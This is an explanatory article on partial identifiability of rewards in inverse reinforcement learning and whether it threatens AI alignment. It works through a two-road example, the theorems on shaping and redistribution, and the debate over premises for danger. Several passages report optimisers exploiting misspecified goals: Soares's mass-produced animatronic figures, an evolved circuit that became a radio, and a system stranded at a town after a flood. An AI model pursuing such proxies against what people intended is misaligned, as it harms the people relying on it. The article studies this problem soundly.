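# Whether partial identifiability of rewards is a serious obstacle for AI alignment

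## What it means for a reward to be partly identifiable

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers try to infer what a person or other agent is aiming at from the agent's choices or stated preferences. They usually represent the aim as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. They can then use the learned reward function to train an AI system on tasks for which nobody can write a good rule by hand. Some approaches to AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, depend on reward learning. A long-known difficulty is that many different reward functions usually fit the same behaviour equally well, however much of the behaviour an observer collects. When this happens, researchers call the reward partially identifiable, or ambiguous.

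Researchers disagree about how much partial identifiability matters for alignment. Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly remains unknown and whom that affects, so the definitions need some care.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions open to the agent, and transition dynamics, which give the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a given action in a given state. A reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to the step from state s, through action a, to next state s′. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a whole course of events is the discounted sum of its rewards:

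Return = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and J(π) is its expected return. The policy order ranks all policies by J. The policies at the top are optimal, and the regret of any other policy is how far its expected return under the true reward falls below the best, J(best) − J(π).

Most of what follows uses one small example. A traveller at S wants to reach a goal G, where the journey ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A short road leads straight to G for a reward of 5. A long road leads first to a town M, for a reward of 0, and then from M to G for a reward of 8. The short road has a return of 5 and the long road has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the optimal policy is to go through M. A traveller who always takes the short road has a regret of 2.2.

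### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour supplies the data, and infers a reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), beginning with a characterisation of every reward for which a given policy is optimal. Economists have long studied nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and describe the largest published real-world application they know of. A team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

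To infer a reward from a policy, the observer needs a behaviour model, which is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour. Most IRL algorithms use one of three behaviour models, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). The simplest is optimality, under which the demonstrator takes only the best available actions.

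People make mistakes, so many algorithms assume Boltzmann rationality instead. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally ever after. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses a with probability

P(a in s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all actions b available in s. Every action has some chance, better actions have a higher one, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1 the traveller at S takes the long road with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)), or about 90 per cent of the time.

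The maximum causal entropy (MCE) model is closely related to the Boltzmann-rational model. The demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is the entropy of the action probabilities in each state. The choice rule keeps its exponential form, but the value of future states now includes the bonus. Suppose M had two onward roads, each worth 8. A Boltzmann-rational traveller would still value M at 8. An MCE traveller with a bonus weight of 1 would value it at 8 + ln 2, about 8.7, and would take the long road 94 per cent of the time. In the original example M has only one onward road, so the two models coincide. Skalse and Abate motivate MCE with the example of a rail passenger who might miss a connection, and so may sensibly prefer the direct train even if the route with changes is faster according to the timetable.

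Economists derive the same formula from different assumptions. They assume that the agent always picks the best option, but that part of each option's payoff is a shock only the agent can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for suitably scaled shocks the economists' model and MCE give identical policies from identical rewards, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which model is correct. Rawat and Rust find the economists' model more natural, since it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy.

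A person's planner is the process that turns their reward into behaviour, including any biases. Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's model of the demonstrator's behaviour and how the demonstrator actually behaves. It causes its own problems, but the reward remains ambiguous even when the observer's model is exactly right.

### The feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat every piece of feedback as a constraint on the unknown reward. The rewards that satisfy the constraint form its feasible set. If the feedback is the policy of an optimal demonstrator, the feasible set contains every reward under which that policy has the highest possible expected return. If the feedback is a person's statement that one course of events is no better than another, the set contains every reward that gives the first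 no higher return than the second. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from comparisons of this sort. When there are several pieces of feedback, the rewards that satisfy all of them are the intersection of the feasible sets, so adding feedback can shrink the intersection but never enlarge it. If the intersection still contains anything besides the true reward, the reward is partially identifiable.

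The feasible set for the two roads can be written as an inequality. Let x be the reward on the short road, y the reward from S to M, and z the reward from M to G. An observer who sees an optimal traveller always go through M learns only that y + 0.9z is at least x. Half of all possible triples meet that condition, including the true reward with all its numbers doubled and x = y = z = 0. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the general form of this last case as its first example: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the one observed.

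A Boltzmann-rational traveller is more informative, because the frequency of each choice depends on the size of the gap between the roads. If the observer knows that β is 1, a 90 per cent share for the long road means that

y + 0.9z − x = 2.2.

The zero reward no longer fits, because it implies an even split. Neither does the doubled reward, which implies a share of almost 99 per cent. (An observer who did not know β could not exclude the doubled reward, because halving β would cancel the doubling.) But the share gives only one equation in three unknowns, so infinitely many rewards still fit.

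### Three ways for rewards to differ without a trace

The solutions are not a jumble. They differ from one another by a transformation that Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that gives a number to each state, with zero for states where everything ends, and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

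It works like a loan that the agent receives on entering a state and repays on leaving. If Φ(M) = 10 and Φ = 0 elsewhere, the step from S to M now has a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the step from M to G has a reward of 8 − 10 = −2. The return of the long road is 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2, as before. But the new reward is very different as a description of what the traveller cares about, because the traveller now seems to value reaching M and dislike going on to G.

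The same cancellation happens on any path. Each Φ added at one step is subtracted at the next, leaving only the starting state's, so every return from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀). Since this shift is the same for every option, it cannot affect the choice between them. In the Boltzmann formula, shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action a, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes the general point that choice probabilities of this form depend only on the differences between action values in a state.

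| Reward function | S to G | S to M | M to G | Return, short road | Return, long road | Share taking long road (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 7.2 | 90% |
| Shaped, Φ(M) = 10 | 5 | 9 | −2 | 5 | 7.2 | 90% |
| Shaped, Φ(M) = 10 and Φ(S) = 3 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 4.2 | 90% |
| Logarithm of the choice probabilities | −2.3 | −0.1 | 0 | −2.3 | −0.1 | 90% |

The last row shows a reward that, as Rawat and Rust point out, an observer can always construct by taking the logarithm of each action's observed probability. It fits the behaviour perfectly, but it only records what the traveller did and contains nothing about why the traveller wanted to reach G. Yet it too is a shaped version of the original reward, with Φ equal to the value of each state.

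Counting parameters explains how much freedom shaping allows. In a world with n states and k actions, a policy has n(k − 1) free probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. A reward that depends on state and action has nk numbers, which is n more than the policy has. Φ accounts for exactly this difference, because it has one number for each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and positive rescaling may alter the optimal policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

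Someone who does know the environment can find further changes that leave behaviour alone. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define one that exploits chance. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same:

E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)] for every s and a,

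where E averages over next states s′ according to the transition dynamics. Suppose the short road ends in a ditch one time in five, and the journey is over either way. One reward gives 5 for either outcome. Another gives 10 for reaching G and −15 for the ditch. The averages agree, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, and the traveller behaves identically under both. An observer who only sees which road the traveller takes cannot tell indifference to ditches from dread of them.

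Next-state redistribution creates ambiguity only if the reward may depend on where an action leads. Much of the earlier work, including *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), let the reward depend only on the state and action, so this ambiguity did not arise. Skalse and Abate think it is more than an artefact of notation. The rewards for an action's possible outcomes can always be replaced by their average, but that average is correct only for one set of transition dynamics, so anyone considering several sets has to keep the outcomes separate. People also seem to care about outcomes themselves, not just about the actions that sometimes lead to them.

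The remaining ambiguity concerns steps that cannot be reached from the starting state, where the reward can be any number. If no road connects S to an island, the traveller's choices carry no information about rewards on the island. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for MCE-style behaviour in a fixed environment, that the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on steps that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy. MCE and Boltzmann demonstrators give every action some probability, so for them these are just the unreachable steps. An optimal demonstrator may also leave whole reachable regions unvisited. Skalse and colleagues note that the reward there can vary widely but not without limit, because a large enough reward would have made a visit worthwhile.

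### What more data can and cannot do

Some uncertainty about rewards is sampling error. Suppose an observer has seen the traveller make ten trips, nine of them by the long road. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the two returns runs from roughly 0.2 to 6. After a million trips with the same proportions, the interval narrows to 2.2 ± 0.01. But the extra trips don't narrow down how the long road's reward is split between its two legs. Rewards of 0 and 8 still fit perfectly, as do 9 and −2. Kang explains that if two rewards produce the same policy, the data have the same distribution under both, so no estimator that uses only those data can separate them.

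A different kind of data can sometimes tell such rewards apart. Cao and colleagues show that, for entropy-regularised demonstrators, behaviour under two different discounts, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. In the two-road example, suppose the observer also sees the traveller make trips when impatient, with the same rewards but γ = 0.5. If the legs of the long road are worth 0 and 8, its return drops to 4, less than the short road's 5, and the traveller takes it only 27 per cent of the time. If they are worth 9 and −2, its return is 8 and the traveller takes it 95 per cent of the time. A few dozen impatient trips would therefore be enough to distinguish two rewards that a million patient trips could not. Solving the two equations together gives z = 8 exactly, leaving unknown only a single amount that could be added to both roads out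 of S.

Claims that no amount of data can fully identify a reward apply only to the kind of data considered. In practice, the observer needs a second kind of data to distinguish between rewards that fit the first equally well, and the demonstrator's reward must stay the same across both.

Analysts can also remove the ambiguity by assumption. Economists commonly fix the reward of one anchor action in every state. In a classic study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the analyst treats as given. The policy, the dynamics and the discount then determine all the other rewards. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, since it does not limit which behaviour the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Both are partly right. Anchoring never worsens the fit, but if the assumed value is wrong, the estimated reward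 is wrong too, and the error can't be detected from the fit.

### When ambiguity is harmless

It does not follow that an observer needs to find the one true reward. Someone who only wants to advise the traveller which road to take from S can use any of the first three rows of the table, or even the last. Skalse and colleagues turn this observation into a definition. Let f be a data source, understood as a function that takes a reward and returns everything an observer would see with unlimited data of that kind. Let g be a use, a function that takes a reward and returns whatever the user wants from it, such as an optimal policy. The data source suffices for the use if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

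f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For a given use, any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish must lead to the same result. The ambiguity tolerance of that use is the range of differences between rewards that do not affect the result.

In the two-road example, let f be the Boltzmann-rational policy with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Knowing f is enough to determine the optimal policy on the same map, because every reward in the feasible set puts the long road 2.2 ahead. It is not enough to determine the total return the traveller can expect, for which the table has both 7.2 and 4.2, or the reward for arriving at M, which could be 0, 9 or 6. Whether a reward is "too ambiguous" therefore depends on what it will be used for. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f itself, so processing the data cannot remove the ambiguity.

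The condition is so strict that it does not distinguish between a feasible set whose rewards lead to slightly different policies and one whose rewards lead to disastrously different ones. Lazzati and Metelli object to it for this reason and prefer to measure the loss. When the reward is used to choose a policy, the loss is the regret defined above, and a reward learned with some ambiguity may still be good enough if the worst possible regret is small.

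Acting on a learned reward is one more use g, and whether the ambiguity matters depends on what g includes. The AI system may work in the same environment where the demonstrator was observed, or there may be a deployment shift, meaning that the reward is used in different conditions from those in which it was learned. Skalse and colleagues show that, for a fixed environment, most common data sources are enough to compute an optimal policy, but that a change in the transition dynamics can remove this guarantee. Researchers who accept both theorems can still disagree about which one applies to real AI systems, how much of the reward such systems need, and whether errors in the behaviour model would do more harm. They dispute which differences inside a feasible set, such as the difference between (0, 8) and (9, −2) or between a traveller who dreads ditches and one who does not mind them, could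 change what a deployed system does.

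## How an inference problem became an argument about AI alignment

Researchers knew that rewards were ambiguous long before anyone treated this as a safety problem. Stuart Russell wrote about inferring rewards in a short 1998 conference paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. Cao and colleagues credit him with observing there that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. For well over a decade, this was mainly a nuisance for algorithm designers.

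### Picking one reward out of many

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal.

They also described all the other solutions, for rewards that depend only on the state. In the notation of Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

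(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward for arriving in each state. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a is the same table for action a. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards from following the observed policy. The left-hand side compares following the policy now with taking action a for one step and then returning to the policy. If no such one-step change increases the total discounted reward from any state, the policy is optimal. When R = 0, both sides are zero, so the condition holds whatever the policy is.

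Suppose the traveller's rewards depend on the place reached, with m for arriving at the town M and g for arriving at the goal G. The short road has a return of g and the long road m + 0.9g. An observer who sees the traveller always go through M learns only that m is at least 0.1g.

Ng and Russell needed a single reward, so they chose the one that separates the observed policy most clearly from its rivals. Their rule takes the gap in each state between the observed action and the next best one, adds up the gaps, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards:

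maximise Σ [gap in state s − λ|R(s)|], with every reward kept within fixed bounds.

The idea is that a reward explains behaviour better if it makes that behaviour clearly best rather than barely best. The rule excludes the zero reward whenever some other reward scores above zero, and a computer can solve it quickly as a linear programme. It is a much less reliable guide to motives. In the example the gap is m − 0.1g. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10 and there is no penalty, the rule picks m = 10 and g = −10, which describes a traveller who loves the town and hates the destination. With λ = 0.5 it picks m = 10 and g = 0. If the true values are m = 2 and g = 5, both answers give the correct route but the wrong reason for the journey.

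### Users who only needed the behaviour

People who wanted a machine to drive or fly as well as an expert did not need to identify the expert's reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) concede that their algorithm may never recover that reward, but they prove that the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert's under that unknown reward.

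The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = θ · φ(s). For a driver, the features might be speed and distance from the kerb. The expected return of a policy is then J(π) = θ · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature. If the machine's totals match the driver's, its expected return matches too, whatever the driver's weights θ are, so the algorithm doesn't need to know θ.

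*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes most earlier work as aiming to mimic optimal behaviour in the environments it was given, without trying to generalise to new tasks. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish imitation, where the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones, from finding out what someone wants, where they must be.

Identifiability mattered more to economists, since they often wanted to know what people would do under conditions nobody had observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data provide little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. A team estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. It found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on petrol could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and cut emissions.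 A model that only reproduced Danish drivers' current behaviour could not have supported that conclusion.

### Learned rewards as goals for powerful machines

In January 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of highly capable AI, published *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a report on how a superintelligent machine could learn what to value. It begins with the difficulty of writing goals down by hand. One researcher had suggested training a system to recognise happiness in faces and voices, and then building a machine to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares objects that such a machine would mass-produce cheap animatronic figures. In ordinary experience, things that look like happy people are about two metres tall and matter morally. But the proposed goal specifies neither size nor moral worth, so the machine could produce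 the most happy-looking things by making them small and morally worthless.

Soares therefore considers machines that learn values from examples of good and bad outcomes, where ambiguity becomes a safety problem. Examples of happy and suffering people fit the rule that happiness is good, but they fit equally well the rule that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are good, unless they include an animatronic figure labelled worthless. Soares concludes that a safe learner must find the dimensions on which it has no data "and query the operators about these ambiguities". This could be hard to get right, because a system might spend weeks asking about irrelevant dimensions, such as wind patterns and elevation, and ask whether brains matter only long after its programmers had lost interest. Taylor et al. (2016) put the same problem first in a list of eight research topics, calling it "inductive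 ambiguity identification".

Soares's report does not make the later argument about IRL, because the ambiguity it describes is in labelled outcomes, not behaviour. Soares's objection to IRL is instead that human preferences may not be expressible in terms of what people observe. For example, someone whose friend must go into hiding may be content with a false report that the friend is safe, but would not be if they knew the truth.

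In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues made IRL itself part of the proposal. They open with Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They propose a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. They too say little about ambiguity. In reviewing earlier work, they remark that "there will be many reward functions consistent with this constraint" and that the margin rule selects one. In their own framework, the constraints shape the robot's belief about the reward, so the robot need not commit to a single reward.

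They criticize ordinary IRL for two different reasons. First, it has the robot adopt the person's reward as its own, but a robot that sees someone wanting coffee should fetch it for them rather than want coffee itself. Second, people who demonstrate a task efficiently may teach the robot very little. In one of their simulations, a demonstrator goes straight to the most rewarding part of a grid and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where the best place is. A demonstrator who also visits a second good area conveys far more about the reward.

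Hadfield-Menell and colleagues end by calling for machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that their work considers only a single environment, where "the unidentifiability issue of IRL still exists". Watching the human for longer in that environment would not help the robot choose between rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Russell later presented the proposal to general readers in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), which describes machines that start out uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour.

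Rohin Shah's 2018 sequence of essays, *Value Learning*, made explicit how much reward inference would have to achieve. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious version as learning an explicit utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function, from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture "what humans care about" well enough for the system to do better than people could. Shah points out that much IRL work could at best match human performance. A later essay, *What is narrow value learning?*, contrasts this with narrow value learning, which concerns the behaviour a system produces, typically in a limited domain.

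This distinction is why the old remedy stopped working. Abbeel and Ng could ignore the weights θ because they had an expert's feature totals to match. A system meant to outperform every expert has no such totals, so it has to rely on the reward itself.

Shah's opening essay does not list ambiguity among the obstacles. Shah sets practical problems aside by assuming unlimited computing power and data, including data from people placed in simulated worlds with false memories. A reader raised ambiguity in the comments, writing that if you observe only actions, "there are many many goals consistent with the actions you see". Shah replied that the next four essays made almost exactly the reader's points, and that ambitious value learning was probably the wrong aim.

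### Ambiguity that experiments can remove

Shah's simulated worlds resemble a method that Amin and Singh had already analysed. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that two rewards are equivalent only when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. They call this ambiguity representational and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. Any other ambiguity is experimental, meaning that the rewards have different optimal policies in at least one environment.

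Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. An observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. If the agent heads for y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven, the observer learns that y is rewarding and roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

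An experimenter who can set the dynamics at will needs remarkably few experiments. The method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, within each pair, where to stay. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst.
2. For every remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is then 1 − α.

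The second stage runs on all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. Fewer than 30 experiments are enough for 1,000 states and a tolerance of 0.01. No series of experiments can rule out the zero reward, so Amin and Singh require the method to work only for agents that care about something.

They consider such complete control of the environment unrealistic, and also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. As a baseline, they applied Ng and Russell's margin rule to single mazes, trying 100 random mazes and ten settings of the penalty. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. This is good evidence that the rule does not recover rewards, though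 Ng and Russell did not claim that it would.

It is harder to be sure that a person's reward stays the same across environments. In the discussion of Shah's essay, a reader objected that someone given different life experiences would become a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, but conceded that if the objection holds, any plan to have an AI maximise a person's true utility function is doomed. In that case, experiments that vary the environment could add ambiguity about the reward instead of removing it.

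### The argument in premises

Together these works supply an argument that neither Soares nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in full:

1. Human behaviour, however much of it a system observes, fits many reward functions, and these disagree about things people care about.
2. A powerful system that maximises one of these rewards will act on the points that the behaviour left open.
3. What it does there can be very bad for the people it learned from.

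If all three are true, learning a reward from behaviour is not by itself a safe way to give a powerful system its goals. In the traveller example, suppose a flood closes the road from M to G. A traveller with m = 2 and g = 5 would switch to the short road. A system using the margin rule's reward of m = 10 and g = 0 would go to M and stop there, although it had predicted every earlier trip correctly.

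The argument depends more on the second half of premise 1 than on the first. Theorems show that behaviour does not determine the scale of a reward, but doubling every reward does no harm. The argument works only if the ambiguity includes differences like the one between people and animatronic figures, and a proof that many rewards fit the behaviour does not establish that.

For premise 2, Soares quotes Russell's 2014 remark that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Soares also cites a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm was meant to design an oscillating circuit. Instead, it turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. The case shows that a search can exploit what its designers overlooked, but the result was merely odd. For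 premise 3, Soares relies on the thesis that human value is fragile, so that failure on a single dimension could destroy nearly all of it. The report assumes this thesis without arguing for it.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. De Font-Reaulx (2025) disputes premise 1 in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He agrees that people care about far more than their actions can show, but argues that their values have a rational structure that lets an AI system infer some from others. Someone who values their children's health and knows that clean water protects it presumably values clean water too, even if they have never had to act on that value. Whether this removes the dangerous ambiguities depends on how closely human values follow such a structure.

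Premise 2 attracts the most opposition. Researchers who consider ambiguity harmless in a fixed environment deny that the undetermined parts of the reward affect what the system does there. Those who think deployment always changes the environment reply that these parts will eventually affect the system's behaviour. Supporters of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approach question whether the system must settle on one reward at all, since it could ask or defer instead. Soares mentions another possible solution in a footnote, a system that optimises less hard, and calls it promising.

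If only the decision-relevant part of a reward matters, premise 3 is open to doubt, because a reward can be ambiguous in many respects while the worst possible regret stays small. Shah similarly allows that missing the ideal utility function might produce a result that is "only very slightly suboptimal", but warns in the same essay that small errors in a specification can lead to bad results.

Other researchers accept the conclusion but think premise 1 understates the problem, because the usual proofs of ambiguity assume that the observer knows how a person's reward produces their behaviour. Paul Christiano, whose essay Shah included in the sequence, thinks the hard part is modelling people's mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann about learning the reward and the behaviour model together.

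## The view that reward ambiguity is harmless when the environment stays the same

A simple reply to the argument in premises is that ambiguity about the reward matters only if it affects what the system does. For each of the main kinds of data in reward learning, Skalse and colleagues worked out which rewards remain in the feasible set when the data are unlimited. For most kinds, all of these rewards have the same best policy in the environment the data came from. Skalse and Abate extended the analysis and concluded that the ambiguity left by Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators is "unproblematic", as long as the reward is used only in that environment and the behaviour model is right.

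### What demonstrations determine

Consider first a demonstrator who always acts optimally. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward R′ fits this behaviour exactly when there is a number Ψ(s) for every state such that

E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality for the demonstrator's actions and for no others. Ψ turns out to be the value of each state under R′. The demonstrator's actions achieve this value and all other actions fall short of it, but the values themselves can be anything.

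If Ψ(M) = 20 and Ψ(S) = 3 in the two-roads example, the step from M to G must be worth 20, and the step from S to M must be worth −15, since −15 + 0.9 × 20 = 3. The short road can be worth anything below 3, say −100. A traveller with these rewards always goes through M, as does one with the original rewards, but the short road is now 103 worse than the long one instead of 2.2 worse.

The theorem requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action some of the time. Otherwise an observer could not infer that an unused action is inferior, and the zero reward would fit any behaviour again. Skalse and colleagues think little harm follows if this assumption is false, because a learner that relies on it will reject some good actions but never recommend a bad one. They also have to exclude the odd possibility that a demonstrator with two equally good actions could encode the entire reward function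 in the decimal digits of the probability of choosing the first.

That all these rewards agree about the best policies is true almost by definition, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge. The result for imperfect demonstrators is less obvious. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The proof works backwards from behaviour to reward:

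1. Take the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities and divide it by β. The result is the difference between their Q values, so the policy determines every such difference within a state.
2. If two rewards give the same differences, their Q values in a state can differ only by an amount that is the same for every action. Potential shaping, with that amount as Φ, removes it.
3. Once the Q values agree, the average rewards must agree too, because an action's average reward is its Q value minus the discounted value of the states it leads to. Any remaining disagreement is next-state redistribution.

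The same reasoning works for MCE demonstrators, using Q values that include the entropy bonus, and the ambiguity is identical.

### Why mistakes are informative

An observer learns more from an imperfect demonstrator than from a perfect one because the frequency of a mistake depends on how bad it is. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational traveller takes the worse road about 48 per cent of the time if it is worse by 0.1, 10 per cent if it is worse by 2.2, and less than 1 per cent if it is worse by 5. A perfect traveller always takes the better road in all three cases.

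Mistakes that don't depend on the stakes don't reveal how much better one option is than another. If a traveller takes the best road except on one trip in ten, when he picks at random however much the roads differ in value, an observer who knows this habit can work out which road is best, but not by how much.

The same principle applies to the comparisons used in RLHF. In the usual model, a person who sees two trajectories, or courses of events, with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

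P(prefer second) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

An observer can compare every trajectory with one reference trajectory and calculate the difference in their returns from how often each is preferred. This determines all the returns up to a single unknown constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only remaining ambiguity in the reward comes from potential shaping in which Φ has the same value at every starting state, and from arbitrary changes on unreachable steps.

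If people can also compare fragments of trajectories, even the ambiguity from shaping disappears. The observer can ask them to compare taking one step with taking none. If a share p of answers favours the step, the step's reward is ln(p / (1 − p)) / β. Repeating this recovers the reward of every step except those that can never happen.

Comparisons can therefore reveal preferences that demonstrations leave ambiguous. The road a traveller takes does not show whether they dread ditches. But when comparing a journey that reaches the goal with one that ends in the ditch, a traveller who did not mind ditches would be indifferent, while one who dreaded them would almost never choose the ditch.

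Skalse and colleagues stress that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. With many other patterns of error, an observer could not calculate the size of a difference from how often mistakes occur.

### When two rewards rank every policy alike

Even if all the candidate rewards agree on the best policy, that may not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that finding the best policy is often impossible in complex tasks such as robotics. In those tasks, a reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

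*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that two rewards give the same ordering of policies in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

The policy order contains more information than a ranking of roads. Suppose there is also a coastal road from S to G, worth 6. The long road is still best at 7.2 and the short road worst at 5. A traveller who tosses a coin to choose between the long and short roads gets 6.1 on average, slightly more than the coastal road gives. If the coastal road were worth 6.5, the three roads would keep their order, but the coin toss would do worse than the coastal road. A ranking of all policies, including random ones, therefore fixes the relative sizes of the gaps between the roads' values.

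The proof rests on a way of describing policies as points in space. For each step, count how often a policy takes it on average, with later occurrences discounted. The list of these counts is called the policy's occupancy measure. If a traveller takes the long road with probability p and the short road otherwise, the counts are 1 − p for the short road, p for the step to M and 0.9p for the step from M to G. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding up gives

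J = 5(1 − p) + 0 × p + 8 × 0.9p = 5 + 2.2p.

The expected return is always a weighted sum of this kind, with the rewards as weights. With three roads out of S, the occupancy measures form a triangle with one road at each corner. Policies with the same return lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different returns are parallel, like contours on an even slope. Two rewards rank all policies the same way only if their lines are parallel and their returns increase towards the same side. The expected return under one reward is then a positive multiple of the expected return under the other, plus a constant.

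Rescaling the reward accounts for the multiple and potential shaping for the constant. Next-state redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, as does potential shaping with a potential that averages zero over the starting states. Skalse and Abate show by counting dimensions that every change with this property consists of one or both of these. With two states and two actions, for example, a reward function has eight numbers, one for each combination of state, action and next state. The occupancy measures span three dimensions, so the changes that affect no policy's return span five. Redistribution accounts for four of these and shaping for one. The same count works for any number of states and actions, as long as every state is reachable.

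Boltzmann-rational and MCE demonstrators leave the reward ambiguous only up to shaping and redistribution, neither of which changes the policy order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that any learning algorithm based on either model will therefore, if the model is correct, arrive at a reward with the same policy order as the true one.

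This result is stronger than successful imitation, because the order covers policies that nobody has demonstrated, including better ones. The traveller who takes the long road 90 per cent of the time averages 6.98. A system that learns any reward in the feasible set and optimises it will take the long road every time and get 7.2. It may have learned that the traveller loves the town M, or dreads ditches, when neither is true, but on this map it would act exactly as a system with the true reward would. In a fixed environment, premise 2 of the argument for danger therefore fails for these data sources, because the system acts the same way whichever feasible reward it learns.

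| Data source, with unlimited data | What remains unknown | Fixes the best policies? | Fixes the policy order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes | Rarely |
| Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator | Potential shaping, next-state redistribution | Yes | Yes |
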